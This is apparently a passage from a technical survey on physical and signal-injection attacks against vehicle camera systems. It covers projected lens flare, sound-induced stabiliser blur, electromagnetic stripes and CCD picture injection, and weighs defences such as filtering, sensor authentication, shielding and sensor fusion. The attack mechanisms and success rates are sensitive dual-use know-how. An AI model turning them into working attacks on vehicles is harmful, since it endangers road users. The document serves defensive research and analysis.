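In *GhostImage*, Man, Li and Gerdes (2020) attacked cameras without touching them, by using a projector to create lens flare. Some of the light from any bright source bounces between the elements of a lens and lands elsewhere on the sensor as a faint polygon, known as a ghost. When the source is a projector, the ghost can contain a picture. The projector can therefore stand to one side of a sign and still put a pattern over it in the camera's image. Without the flare, it would have to stand in front of the sign. Automatic exposure makes the ghost stand out more, because the camera responds to the bright light by darkening the background.

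Success rates reached 100% at short range but fell sharply with distance. The number of projected pixels that fit inside the ghost shrinks with the square of the distance. Man and colleagues could project 32 by 32 pixels from one metre, but their formula gives only 8 by 8 for the same equipment at four metres. A picture of a stop sign soon becomes unrecognisable as its resolution falls, so an attacker who knows the classifier does better with a coarse pattern computed to fool it. Man and colleagues did not restrict the attack to small perturbations, because people do not usually look at the images such a system processes.

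### Sound and electromagnetic interference

Signal injection disturbs the sensor or its wiring without changing the scene. In *Poltergeist* (2021), Ji, Cheng and colleagues used sound to attack image stabilisation. A stabilised camera measures its own shaking with a motion sensor and compensates for it. Sound at the right pitch makes the sensor's moving part resonate, so the sensor registers motion that is not there. The stabiliser compensates for this false motion and blurs a picture that would otherwise have been sharp.

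The blur is roughly an average of copies of the image shifted along the path of the false motion, so it acts as a kind of smoothing filter whose direction and length the attacker chooses. It can smear the car in front until a detector misses it, or give a patch of empty road the outline of an object. Ji and colleagues searched for harmful blurs by computer, using images of the target object, and then produced them with sound. They simulated the attack on five detection systems with two sets of driving images. They also aimed sound at a smartphone in a vehicle driving on a city street, at a crossroads, in a tunnel and on a campus road. The attack works by disturbing the camera's stabiliser, so it does not affect cameras without one.

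Electromagnetic interference can affect a camera without such moving parts. *GlitchHiker* (Jiang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) started from the purple stripes that owners of phones, webcams and small computers had occasionally reported for years. The sensor in these devices sends raw data to the ISP row by row over a short cable, which also acts as an antenna. The cable carries each signal on a pair of wires, and the receiver takes the difference between them. This cancels interference that affects both wires equally, but strong interference can affect them unequally and change some bits. In the camera that Jiang and colleagues studied most closely, the receiver detects the error, discards the whole row and puts the next row in its place.

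Demosaicing weakens many fine perturbations, but it greatly amplifies the loss of a single row. The rows of the colour mosaic alternate between blue-green and green-red, so when one goes missing, every row below it moves up one place, and the ISP treats green values as red or blue and the other values as green. Green values are usually the highest, so the picture turns purple from that point down to the next lost row, which restores the alternation.

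Jiang and colleagues produced stripes in the images from eight cameras in their original casings, from up to 30 centimetres away, and could control the stripes' position, width and number. A single stripe hid, created or altered objects with a success rate of up to 98.5% against four object detectors and up to 80.4% against two face detectors. The attack did not have to affect any particular object or face to succeed.

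The traffic images in the *GlitchHiker* dataset were also photographs of a monitor, as Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Understanding Impacts of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Object Detection*. They instead photographed a real street from a bridge and collected 94 pairs of pictures, each with one taken under interference and one without. Their transmitter was about two centimetres from the camera's cable. Three detectors trained on general photographs lost 4.8 to 5.9 points of mean average precision.

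The detectors differed much more after further training on the street scenes. Under attack, YOLOv8 fell from 68.0% to 31.1%, while Co-DETR, which uses a transformer, fell only from 90.3% to 88.4%. Zhang, Yang and colleagues suggest that the transformer design makes Co-DETR more robust. However, they did the extra training on the undisturbed photographs, and each attacked photograph is almost identical to one of these except for the stripes, so Co-DETR may have memorised the scenes better. Before the extra training, the attack caused at least one error in 41.5% of the street images for Co-DETR and 85.2% for YOLOv8, which is better evidence that Co-DETR is more robust.

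In *GhostShot* (2025), Ren, Jiang and colleagues inserted recognisable pictures rather than just stripes. Their attack works on CCD sensors, which are an older type than the CMOS sensors in most consumer cameras but remain common in medical, scientific and industrial cameras. In a CCD, the pixels' charges leave the sensor one after another and travel as voltages through a long circuit before a converter turns them into numbers. The circuit picks up interference, which adds to those voltages.

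The converter measures the voltage at regular intervals, so a fast wave can look like a slow one. If it takes ten measurements a second, a wave with eleven cycles a second produces the same readings as a wave with one cycle a second. This effect, called aliasing, explains why a steady radio signal appears as stripes. Because the converter reads the pixels in a fixed order, an attacker who varies the signal over time can brighten or darken chosen parts of the image.

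Earlier attacks of this kind could add noticeable patterns only in the dark. Ren and colleagues added colour patterns in normal light, and their attack worked on all 15 CCD cameras they tested. The inserted pictures made computer vision systems report road objects, forest fires and signs of cancer that did not exist, and read fake QR codes. The results provide little evidence about CMOS cameras, whose pixel signals take a different route.

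### A position that the three-part scheme lacks

In the expression f(P(A(s))), a sticker changes the scene s, and a hacked camera changes the captured data A(s). Sound and interference change A itself. If u stands for the injected signal, the model's decision becomes

f(P(A_u(s))).

Jiang and colleagues describe an attacker who cannot open or wire into the camera, move anything in its view, or hijack its images with malware. This attacker has no access to the scene or the captured data, but still alters the image before the perception software receives it.

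| Attack | What the signal disturbs | Where the change enters |
|---|---|---|
| *Poltergeist* | The motion sensor that guides the stabiliser | While the image forms |
| *GhostShot* | The voltages leaving the pixels | Before conversion to numbers |
| *GlitchHiker* | The digital link to the ISP | After conversion to numbers |

Read literally, the definitions in *FAdeML* put *GlitchHiker* with the captured-data attacks, because it acts after the sensor has acquired the data. They don't cover the other two attacks, which act during acquisition.

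The most useful classification depends on its purpose. For predicting whether preprocessing will stop an attack, it makes sense to treat all three as changes to captured data, since each passes through the ISP and everything after it. The sticker is a closer comparison for judging how hard the attack is to carry out, because the attacker has to get near the camera but not into it.

Neither comparison describes what the attacker can do to the image. A captured-data attacker can write any values, but an attacker using sound can do little more than choose the blur, and one using *GlitchHiker* can do little more than choose the stripes. *GhostShot* comes closest to letting the attacker write any values. Its pattern also bypasses the lens, so it avoids the optical blur that limits a sticker. A complete threat model would therefore state that the attacker is outside the system and that the change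 appears in raw data, and would specify which changes the signal can produce.

### From a missed sign to a missed stop

Attacks with misdetection rates above 70% can leave a driving system's behaviour unchanged, according to Wang and colleagues, who tested three published attacks in five combinations with four detectors. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (Nguyen, Lee and Husain, 2026) gives this finding as a reason to test on hardware.

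Wang and colleagues printed full-size stop signs and filmed them from a car's position on the road, at distances from 45 to 4 metres. They measured how often each detector missed the sign in each of nine distance ranges. A driving simulator then deleted detections at random at the measured rates, while a simulated car tracked objects, planned its path and controlled its speed. The car was tested ten times at each of 25, 30 and 35 miles per hour. It never ran a stop sign, although the strongest attack had a success rate of 71.2%.

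The attacks failed because they were weak at the distances where the car had to detect the sign to stop in time. Stopping from speed v with deceleration a takes v²/2a, which is about 15 metres from 30 miles per hour at 6 metres per second squared. In one of the attacks on YOLO v3, the detector still found the sign in 90.4% of frames at 15 to 20 metres. The car's tracker keeps an object in memory until the detector has missed it in several consecutive frames. If six consecutive misses delete the sign and each frame is independent, the chance that any particular run of six frames deletes it is less than one in a million at a miss rate of 9.6%, and 53% at a miss rate of 90%. Real misses probably come in clusters, since the glare that hides a sign in one frame is often still there in the next, so the simulation may have made the tracker look more reliable than it is.

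The 71.2% figure also exaggerates the attack's strength. It is the unweighted average of the miss rates in nine distance ranges, and the detector, YOLO v2, never recognised a clean sign from more than 20 metres away. Five of the nine ranges therefore count as almost complete successes with or without stickers. The clean sign's miss rate, calculated the same way, is 66.4%, so the attack added only about five percentage points. Between 10 and 20 metres, the detector found the altered sign slightly more often than the clean one. The result is good evidence that these attacks did not affect the simulated car, but it does little to show that a car can cope with losing 70% of the detections it would otherwise have made.

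Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks to suit the car. They restricted EOT to the sizes at which the sign would appear between the braking distance and the greatest distance at which the detector could detect it, and weighted each size s by 1/s². The violation rate rose from zero to about 70% on average, ranging from 10% to 100% across combinations of attack and speed.

In other tests in the same paper, the original attacks sometimes caused violations or collisions. With gentler braking of 3.4 metres per second squared, stopping from 35 miles per hour takes about 36 metres. Under those conditions, an unmodified attack caused violations in 20% of runs with one driving system's tracker settings and 50% with another's. An older attack that uses a pattern printed on a pedestrian's T-shirt led to collisions in about 47% of simulated runs, and the redesigned version in about 82%.

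Zhang, Luo and colleagues look for such conditions across the whole field in their 2025 review of sensor attacks. They draw each attack as a graph of errors, with links showing when one error leads to the next. For example, a misread sign leads to a traffic violation only if the car has no map data showing the sign. Attacks that remove objects have to work in almost every frame, because trackers tolerate occasional misses.

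A vehicle's own software can also make an attack easier. Lidar measures distance with laser pulses, and an attacker with a laser can make it register objects that do not exist. Placing a false object directly in front of the car is difficult, but the attacker can instead create a moving object farther away. The car may then brake hard because its software predicts that the object will cross the car's path.

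Only 4 of the 59 attacks on object detection or localisation in the review had been tested on systems that combine several sensors. Zhang, Luo and colleagues also consider acoustic and electromagnetic attacks hard to carry out because they require close proximity and precise alignment. They built their graphs by hand from published papers, so the graphs show plausible routes to harm but do not measure how often harm occurs.

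The review leaves out end-to-end driving models, which turn sensor data into driving decisions without a separate tracker. Sahu and colleagues tested two of them, Transfuser and Interfuser, on one simulated route of 1,130 metres. They blurred the camera images to imitate *Poltergeist* and added coloured stripes to imitate electromagnetic interference. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each infraction, such as 0.6 for a collision with another vehicle.

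| Simulated disturbance | Transfuser | Interfuser |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 74.2 |
| Blur in every frame | 0.13 | 1.5 |
| Blur in every 11th frame | 36 | 70 |
| Medium stripes in every frame | 69.9 | 100 |
| Severe stripes in every frame | 0.26 | 60 |
| Severe stripes in every 4th frame | 100 | 12.6 |

Constant blur clearly ruined both models' driving. Even blur in every 11th frame, about twice a second, reduced Transfuser's score to 36, which corresponds to two collisions with other vehicles. The results for stripes are too erratic to support firm conclusions. Interfuser scored higher with medium stripes in every frame than with no attack, partly because it drove so cautiously without the attack that it ran out of time. A low score does not always mean a crash, since Transfuser covered about three metres under constant severe stripes and incurred no infraction penalty.

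Sahu and colleagues disturbed all the cameras on the car at once. *GlitchHiker* worked from at most 30 centimetres away, so an attacker would probably need a device beside each camera to disturb them all on a real vehicle.

Memory protected the car in Wang and colleagues' simulation, but it can also preserve an error. In *Out of Sight, Out of Track*, Bouzidi, Liu and colleagues (2026) attacked trackers that use a neural network to carry information about each object from frame to frame. They simulated acoustic blur and electromagnetic stripes within the limits demonstrated on real cameras in earlier experiments. On videos of pedestrians, the trackers' overall score, which measures both how well they detect people and how consistently they identify them, fell by about 5 to 19 points on a 100-point scale. In one example, a brief disturbance at frame 10 made a tracker lose people's identities,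 and it had not recovered them by frame 25. The attack used the trackers' internal gradients and took about three seconds of computing per frame, which is far too slow for live use.

Nguyen and colleagues made changes at all three positions from *FAdeML* on a small physical robot car that followed a track at one to two metres per second. They projected false lane lines onto the floor, altered images between the camera and preprocessing, and altered preprocessed images just before the network read them. The table gives the average deviation from the car's normal steering value, which was 0.018 without an attack.

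| Position | Change | Steering deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-capture | Projected lane lines | 0.274 |
| Captured data | Random noise | 0.196 |
| Captured data | Synthetic road image | 0.342 |
| Filtered data | FGSM | 0.272 |
| Filtered data | PGD | 0.419 |

These numbers cannot be used to rank the positions, because the changes were not equally strong. FGSM could shift each colour value by nearly a quarter of its full range, a conspicuous change. PGD had the same limit but started from a random point and took only ten steps, each a hundredth of that limit, so most of its perturbation was probably random noise. PGD also slowed the car's computer, cutting the frame rate by 68.5%, so some of the steering error may have come from the car acting on old images.

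The projected lines had about as much effect as FGSM but required no access to the car's software and no gradient. The network followed them as it had learned to follow real lines. Nguyen and colleagues did not record whether the car left its lane, so the effect on safety is unknown even for this small vehicle.

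## Which defence stops which attacker

Each defence covers only part of the input path, so an operator who wants to protect the whole path needs several. For example, a filter acts only on changes made before filtering, while a digital signature exposes only changes made after signing.

| Defence | Pre-capture attacker | Captured-data attacker | Filtered-data attacker | Signal injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
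| Filtering and added noise | Partly, mainly against fine patterns | Partly, less if the attacker allows for them | No | Little effect on blur or broad stripes |
| Adversarial training | If the change resembles the training examples | Same condition | Same condition | Same condition |
| Authentication at the sensor | No | Exposes changes made after the sensor | No, unless a further check covers filtered data | Exposes changes to the digital link only |
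| Memory isolation and integrity checks | No | No | Yes, if the attacker is outside the protected area | No |
| Shielding and interference detection | No | No | No | Partly |
| Comparing sensors | If the change does not fool every sensor | If the attacker controls one sensor's data | If the attacker cannot reach the other sensors' data | If the signal disturbs only one sensor |

### Filters and random noise

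Attackers have repeatedly broken fixed filters by computing their perturbations through the filter. *A combination of noise and bilateral filters* (Stalder, Grewe and colleagues, 2026) tests whether random noise makes a filter harder to break. A bilateral filter averages each pixel mainly with nearby pixels of similar brightness, so it smooths flat areas but keeps edges. The preprocessor adds noise to every pixel and then applies this filter several times. The network trains on images processed this way.

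The table gives a small network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 photographs with an ℓ∞ budget of about 8/255. The attack in the last column uses expectation over transformation (EOT) to average over the noise.

| Preprocessing | No attack | Standard attack | EOT attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.5% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Filter | 69.0% | 1.0% | 1.2% |
| Noise | 68.5% | 25.5% | 12.0% |
| Filter, then noise | 67.5% | 28.1% | 15.1% |
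| Noise, then filter | 67.9% | 36.5% | 18.9% |

The filter achieved almost nothing alone, but combining it with the noise gained 11 points under the standard attack. Stalder and colleagues attribute this to the shape of the regions where the network gives a wrong answer. Noise easily moves an image out of a thin region but usually leaves it inside a wide one. A filter pulls the image back towards the original, which helps unless the wrong region begins very close to the original. They have not tested this explanation directly.

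About half of the combined benefit disappeared when the attacker averaged over the noise. The result was similar for a larger network that had also been trained on adversarial examples. The preprocessor raised its accuracy from 58.28% to 67.24% under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, but accuracy was only 62.36% under the EOT version, which averages over the noise. Stalder and colleagues suspect that the filter also hides some gradients. The preprocessor still helped against an attack they designed to get around the hidden gradients, though the gains were smaller at large perturbations.

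All of these attacks change the image before it reaches the preprocessor, so the figures apply to a captured-data attacker, not to one who writes to the input buffer.

### Training on adversarial examples

Adversarial training changes the model itself. In its usual form, it looks for parameters θ that solve

min_θ E[ max_{‖δ‖≤ε} L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

The inner step finds a damaging perturbation for the current network, typically with a few steps of projected gradient descent (PGD), and the outer step adjusts the network to resist it. Stalder and colleagues estimate that this takes around nine times the computation of ordinary training.

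The best earlier network in their comparison, trained with 500 million synthetic images, classified 93.68% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly and 73.71% under AutoAttack at 8/255. Their largest network, which combines adversarial training with the preprocessor, reached 74.32% under AutoAttack and 73.00% under its EOT version. Even though CIFAR-10 contains only small photographs in ten classes, both networks got about a quarter of them wrong under attack.

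Adversarial training can help against an attacker at any position, but only if the attacker's change resembles the training perturbations when it reaches the model. The sharpening filter described earlier multiplies an alternating pattern by 5, so a captured-data attacker who adds that pattern at 2/255 delivers it to the model at 10/255. This exceeds the budget of a network trained at 8/255 on filtered data. Adding the training perturbations before the filter would cover this case, but each training step would then need a gradient through the preprocessing.

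A sticker changes pixels by far more than such budgets allow, though only in a small area. Stalder and colleagues cite earlier work in which adversarial training made networks more vulnerable to kinds of perturbation not used in training. Training cannot defend against a convincing picture of the wrong sign, because that sign is the correct classification.

### Authenticating data at the sensor

A message authentication code (MAC) is a short tag that a sender computes from the data and a secret key. A receiver with the same key recomputes the tag, and if even one pixel has changed, the tags will not match. A digital signature also reveals changes, but it uses a pair of keys, so anyone can check it and only the holder of the private key can produce it.

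In *Signing Right Away*, a 2025 proposal for securing the camera link, the sensor attaches a message authentication code (MAC) to each packet or frame, along with a counter that exposes replayed frames. The data then goes to a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor with its own memory that the ordinary operating system cannot reach. Software there checks the MAC, turns the raw data into a finished picture and signs it.

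A sensor's signature covers exact pixel values, so demosaicing, resizing or blurring the image invalidates it. A system can check the signature before filtering the image, but that check doesn't authenticate the filtered version. To protect the filtered version as well, a component that the receiver trusts has to do the filtering and sign the result.

Apple does this in the cloud with Apple Reference Image, a feature of the iPhone 18 Pro. *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox* (Husain and Nguyen, 2026) describes the steps. The camera sensor signs the raw pixels with a private key that, according to Apple, never leaves the sensor. The phone uploads the complete raw file to Private Cloud Compute, Apple's service for confidential processing. Software there checks the signatures, develops the raw data into a JPEG and obtains a new signature for the JPEG.

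The final signature is only as trustworthy as the program that develops the picture. Before the phone sends anything, it checks that the server is running software from a public list of approved releases. Husain and Nguyen point out that this check identifies the program but doesn't prove how it behaves. In a simplified imitation of the service, they ran two approved programs that passed the same checks and returned identical JPEGs for 27 photographs, but one also kept enough information to reconstruct a small version of each picture. They were studying privacy and do not claim that Apple does this. The same gap could hide tampering, because an approved program that altered pixels would still get a valid signature unless someone noticed by inspecting the software or comparing its output with the raw data.

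MacRumors' *Apple Details How Reference Image Proves a Photo is Real* (2026) reports Apple's promise that a reference image is a real photograph that an iPhone's sensor took at a specific time. A photograph of a stop sign covered in adversarial stickers meets that description, and a photograph of a screen would also pass the signature check.

Authentication can detect signal injection only if the signal corrupts the data after the sensor has signed it. *GhostShot* alters voltages before the sensor digitizes them, so the sensor would sign the disturbed image as genuine. *GlitchHiker* corrupts data on the link after the sensor, so a tag computed inside the sensor would no longer match the data. The attacker could still force the computer to reject frame after frame, which would leave a car without a working camera.

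Authentication also takes time. In the *Signing Right Away* prototype, a reprogrammable chip needed about ten million clock cycles to compute the tag for one frame of 1920 by 1232 pixels. At 30 frames a second, the chip would have to run at 300 MHz or more, which was beyond the prototype's practical limits. Even at that speed, each tag would take 33 milliseconds, during which a car travelling at 30 miles per hour covers about 45 centimetres. *Signing Right Away* concludes that cameras need dedicated cryptographic hardware. Tagging each packet separately would also help, since the receiver could start checking before the whole frame arrived. Apple's method requires an upload to the cloud, so it is unsuitable for a car that has to react at once.

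An attacker who steals a camera's signing key can sign any image as authentic. The security company ElcomSoft extracted signing keys from the firmware of Canon and Nikon cameras in 2010 and 2011, which is why *Signing Right Away* keeps its signing key in the protected part of the processor.

A web service could use sensor signatures to reject photographs that users edited before uploading them, but it would also have to reject unedited photographs from every camera that cannot sign.

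### Random frame widths

Peri and Wool protect a car's camera link without cryptography or new hardware in the camera. Their defence requests a slightly different frame width from the camera each time and checks that the frame it receives matches. A forgery that passes this check often still fails because the wrong width slants the fake sign. The best attack against this defence had a 0.2% chance of keeping a stop sign in view for 0.2 seconds, well short of the time needed to stop a car.

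This result assumes that the attacker cannot intercept the width requests or respond to a frame while it is still arriving. The first packet of each frame also contains the width, so a faster attacker might read it and insert a patch prepared for that size. A MAC does not depend on the attacker being slow, but it requires a camera that can compute one.

### Protecting the input buffer

Malware on the computer can alter the filtered image after the camera's data has passed every check. Memory isolation prevents this by keeping the image in memory that only approved software can reach, such as that of a trusted execution environment. Even malware with administrator rights over the ordinary operating system cannot write there. The filter and model must also use protected memory, or the image will be exposed as it passes between them.

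This is harder when the model runs on a separate accelerator, though data centres have begun to extend the protection to these chips. Husain and Nguyen describe a version of Private Cloud Compute, announced in June 2026, that runs on Google's servers and uses protected Intel processors and NVIDIA graphics chips. They note that users must then trust more companies' hardware and firmware.

An integrity check can supplement isolation. The filter would compute a tag for its output. Just before running the model, the accelerator would verify the tag against the values it received. This would detect a bit flipped by Rowhammer or values altered by a corrupted memory controller, but a Trojan inside the accelerator could still change the image after the check.

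The closest existing system may be *Sentry* (2025), which uses the graphics processor to verify signatures on data as it loads for training or inference. This avoids the delay of loading the data into the main processor's memory first to check it. However, the data can be processed further after the check, so the signature does not necessarily cover the final array that the model reads. No published work appears to measure how well isolation or integrity checks protect an input buffer from an attacker trying to alter it. Neither isolation nor integrity checks would help if the image was already wrong when it reached the filter.

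### Shielding and detecting interference

Ren and colleagues wrapped cameras in several shielding materials and repeated their *GhostShot* attack. Metal plates weakened the injected picture most and sponge least, but no material removed it completely. Shielding dimmed the injected picture without changing its colours much. A camera also needs an opening for light, and interference can enter through it.

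One proposed defence is an analog low-pass filter in front of the analog-to-digital converter, where it can block the attacker's high-frequency signal before sampling. Sampling aliases that signal to lower frequencies, and a digital filter then has no simple way to tell it from the scene.

Another proposal monitors the covered pixels at the edge of the sensor. These pixels receive no light, so an unusual signal from them suggests interference. But the attack can target chosen parts of a picture by varying its signal over time, so an attacker might be able to switch the signal off while the camera reads the covered pixels. Ren and colleagues do not report tests of either proposal.

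Noiseprint and ManTraNet are programs that look for forged areas in finished images. Noiseprint checks for breaks in the pattern of noise that a camera leaves in its pictures. In four examples, it missed the forgery completely in two and marked the wrong areas in the other two. ManTraNet, a neural network that looks for many kinds of editing, found most of the forgeries but also marked scattered spots elsewhere. Human inspection is a weak substitute, since forty volunteers judged real and altered pictures correctly only 58% of the time and missed 85% of the fake cells in medical images.

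Sensors that send out their own signals can make those signals unpredictable, and so harder for an attacker to imitate. According to Zhang, Luo and colleagues, newer lidars vary the timing of their laser pulses or give them a recognisable fingerprint, and some radar defences vary the frequency at random. Researchers have already attacked some of the newer lidars, however. An ordinary camera cannot use this defence because it sends out no signal. Some drones carry several motion sensors that resonate at different pitches, which makes it harder to disturb them all with one sound. The same approach might protect a camera's stabiliser from *Poltergeist*.

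### Comparing several sensors

An attacker who controls one sensor may be unable to make the other sensors agree with it. But combining data from several sensors into one result, known as sensor fusion, does not guarantee that the system will detect the disagreement.

Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, tested five models that combine camera and radar data, two for detecting objects and three for estimating distances. Zhou and colleagues altered recorded driving data from one sensor at a time.

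Vertical motion blur, which *Poltergeist* can produce, reduced the two detectors' accuracy by 14% and 20% at its weakest setting. Average distance errors rose by 48% in one model's main result, 104% in another and 251% in the worst. Radar attacks did much less damage. When the radar's distances were wrong by 200%, detection accuracy fell by 4% and 8%, and average distance errors rose by 13% to 21%.

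Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to the models' reliance on the camera, which provides far more data than the radar. The models also discard or give little weight to radar points that do not match what they detect in the camera image. This protects them against false radar data but limits how much genuine radar data can correct a disturbed image. The study does not compare the fused models with camera-only models under the same blur, so it does not measure how much the radar helped. Its attacks were general disturbances rather than perturbations computed for each model, and a carefully designed radar attack might do more harm.

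Checking whether sensors agree may work better than blending their data, and Zhou and colleagues recommend such checks. The system then needs a rule for disagreements. If it stops whenever one sensor reports a hazard, as Peri and Wool expect a cautious car to do, an attacker can stop it by fooling just one. If it stops only when the sensors agree, an attacker can hide a real hazard by blinding one sensor.

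A change to the scene can affect several sensors at once. Zhang, Luo and colleagues cite an attack that uses a single physical object to fool both a camera and a lidar. Road signs pose a simpler problem, because radar can detect a metal plate but not the number printed on it.

### A roadside camera that reads signs

Suppose a road authority mounts a camera opposite a temporary speed-limit sign and sends its readings to approaching cars. The camera sends raw frames through a cable to a computer in a locked cabinet. The computer filters each frame, stores the result in an input buffer and runs a classifier on it.

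| Access point | Chosen defence | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|
| The sign | Compare readings with a record of the posted limit | Errors in the record |
| The front of the lens | Raise an alarm if the fixed background changes | Changes too slight to trigger the alarm |
| The camera's electronics | Shielding, and a rule that a new reading must last a minute | Interference that lasts longer |
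| The cable | A MAC and a counter on every frame | A stolen key, or a cut cable |
| The cabinet computer | Protected memory for the filter, buffer and model | Flaws in the protected software, and hardware Trojans |
| The message to cars | A signature on each reading | A wrong reading with a valid signature |

This camera is easier to protect than one in a car, because it doesn't have to work quickly. A chip running at 100 MHz could compute the *Signing Right Away* prototype's tag in a tenth of a second, and ten frames a second would be more than enough for a sign that changes once a day. The authority can also wait a minute before accepting a new limit, so an attacker would have to keep up any interference for that long. Ren and colleagues' attack works on CCD cameras and reached at most one metre, even with a directional antenna. A camera with a CMOS sensor would avoid it, as far as anyone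 has shown. The MAC would expose *GlitchHiker*'s changes to the link.

A fixed position also helps the attacker, who knows the camera's distance and angle and so needs a sticker that works from only one viewpoint. The authority can respond by training the classifier on images of the sign with simulated stickers at that distance and angle. The training has to cover a narrower range of conditions than it would for a car's classifier, but an attacker may still find a pattern that it missed.

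A second camera on another pole would help against a dirty lens or interference with one camera, but not against someone replacing the sign with a real one that shows a different limit. Both cameras would read the new limit correctly, every tag and signature would be valid, and only the authority's record would reveal the problem. If that record is reliable enough to override the camera readings, the authority could send cars the limit directly from it and use the cameras to check that the right sign is still standing.
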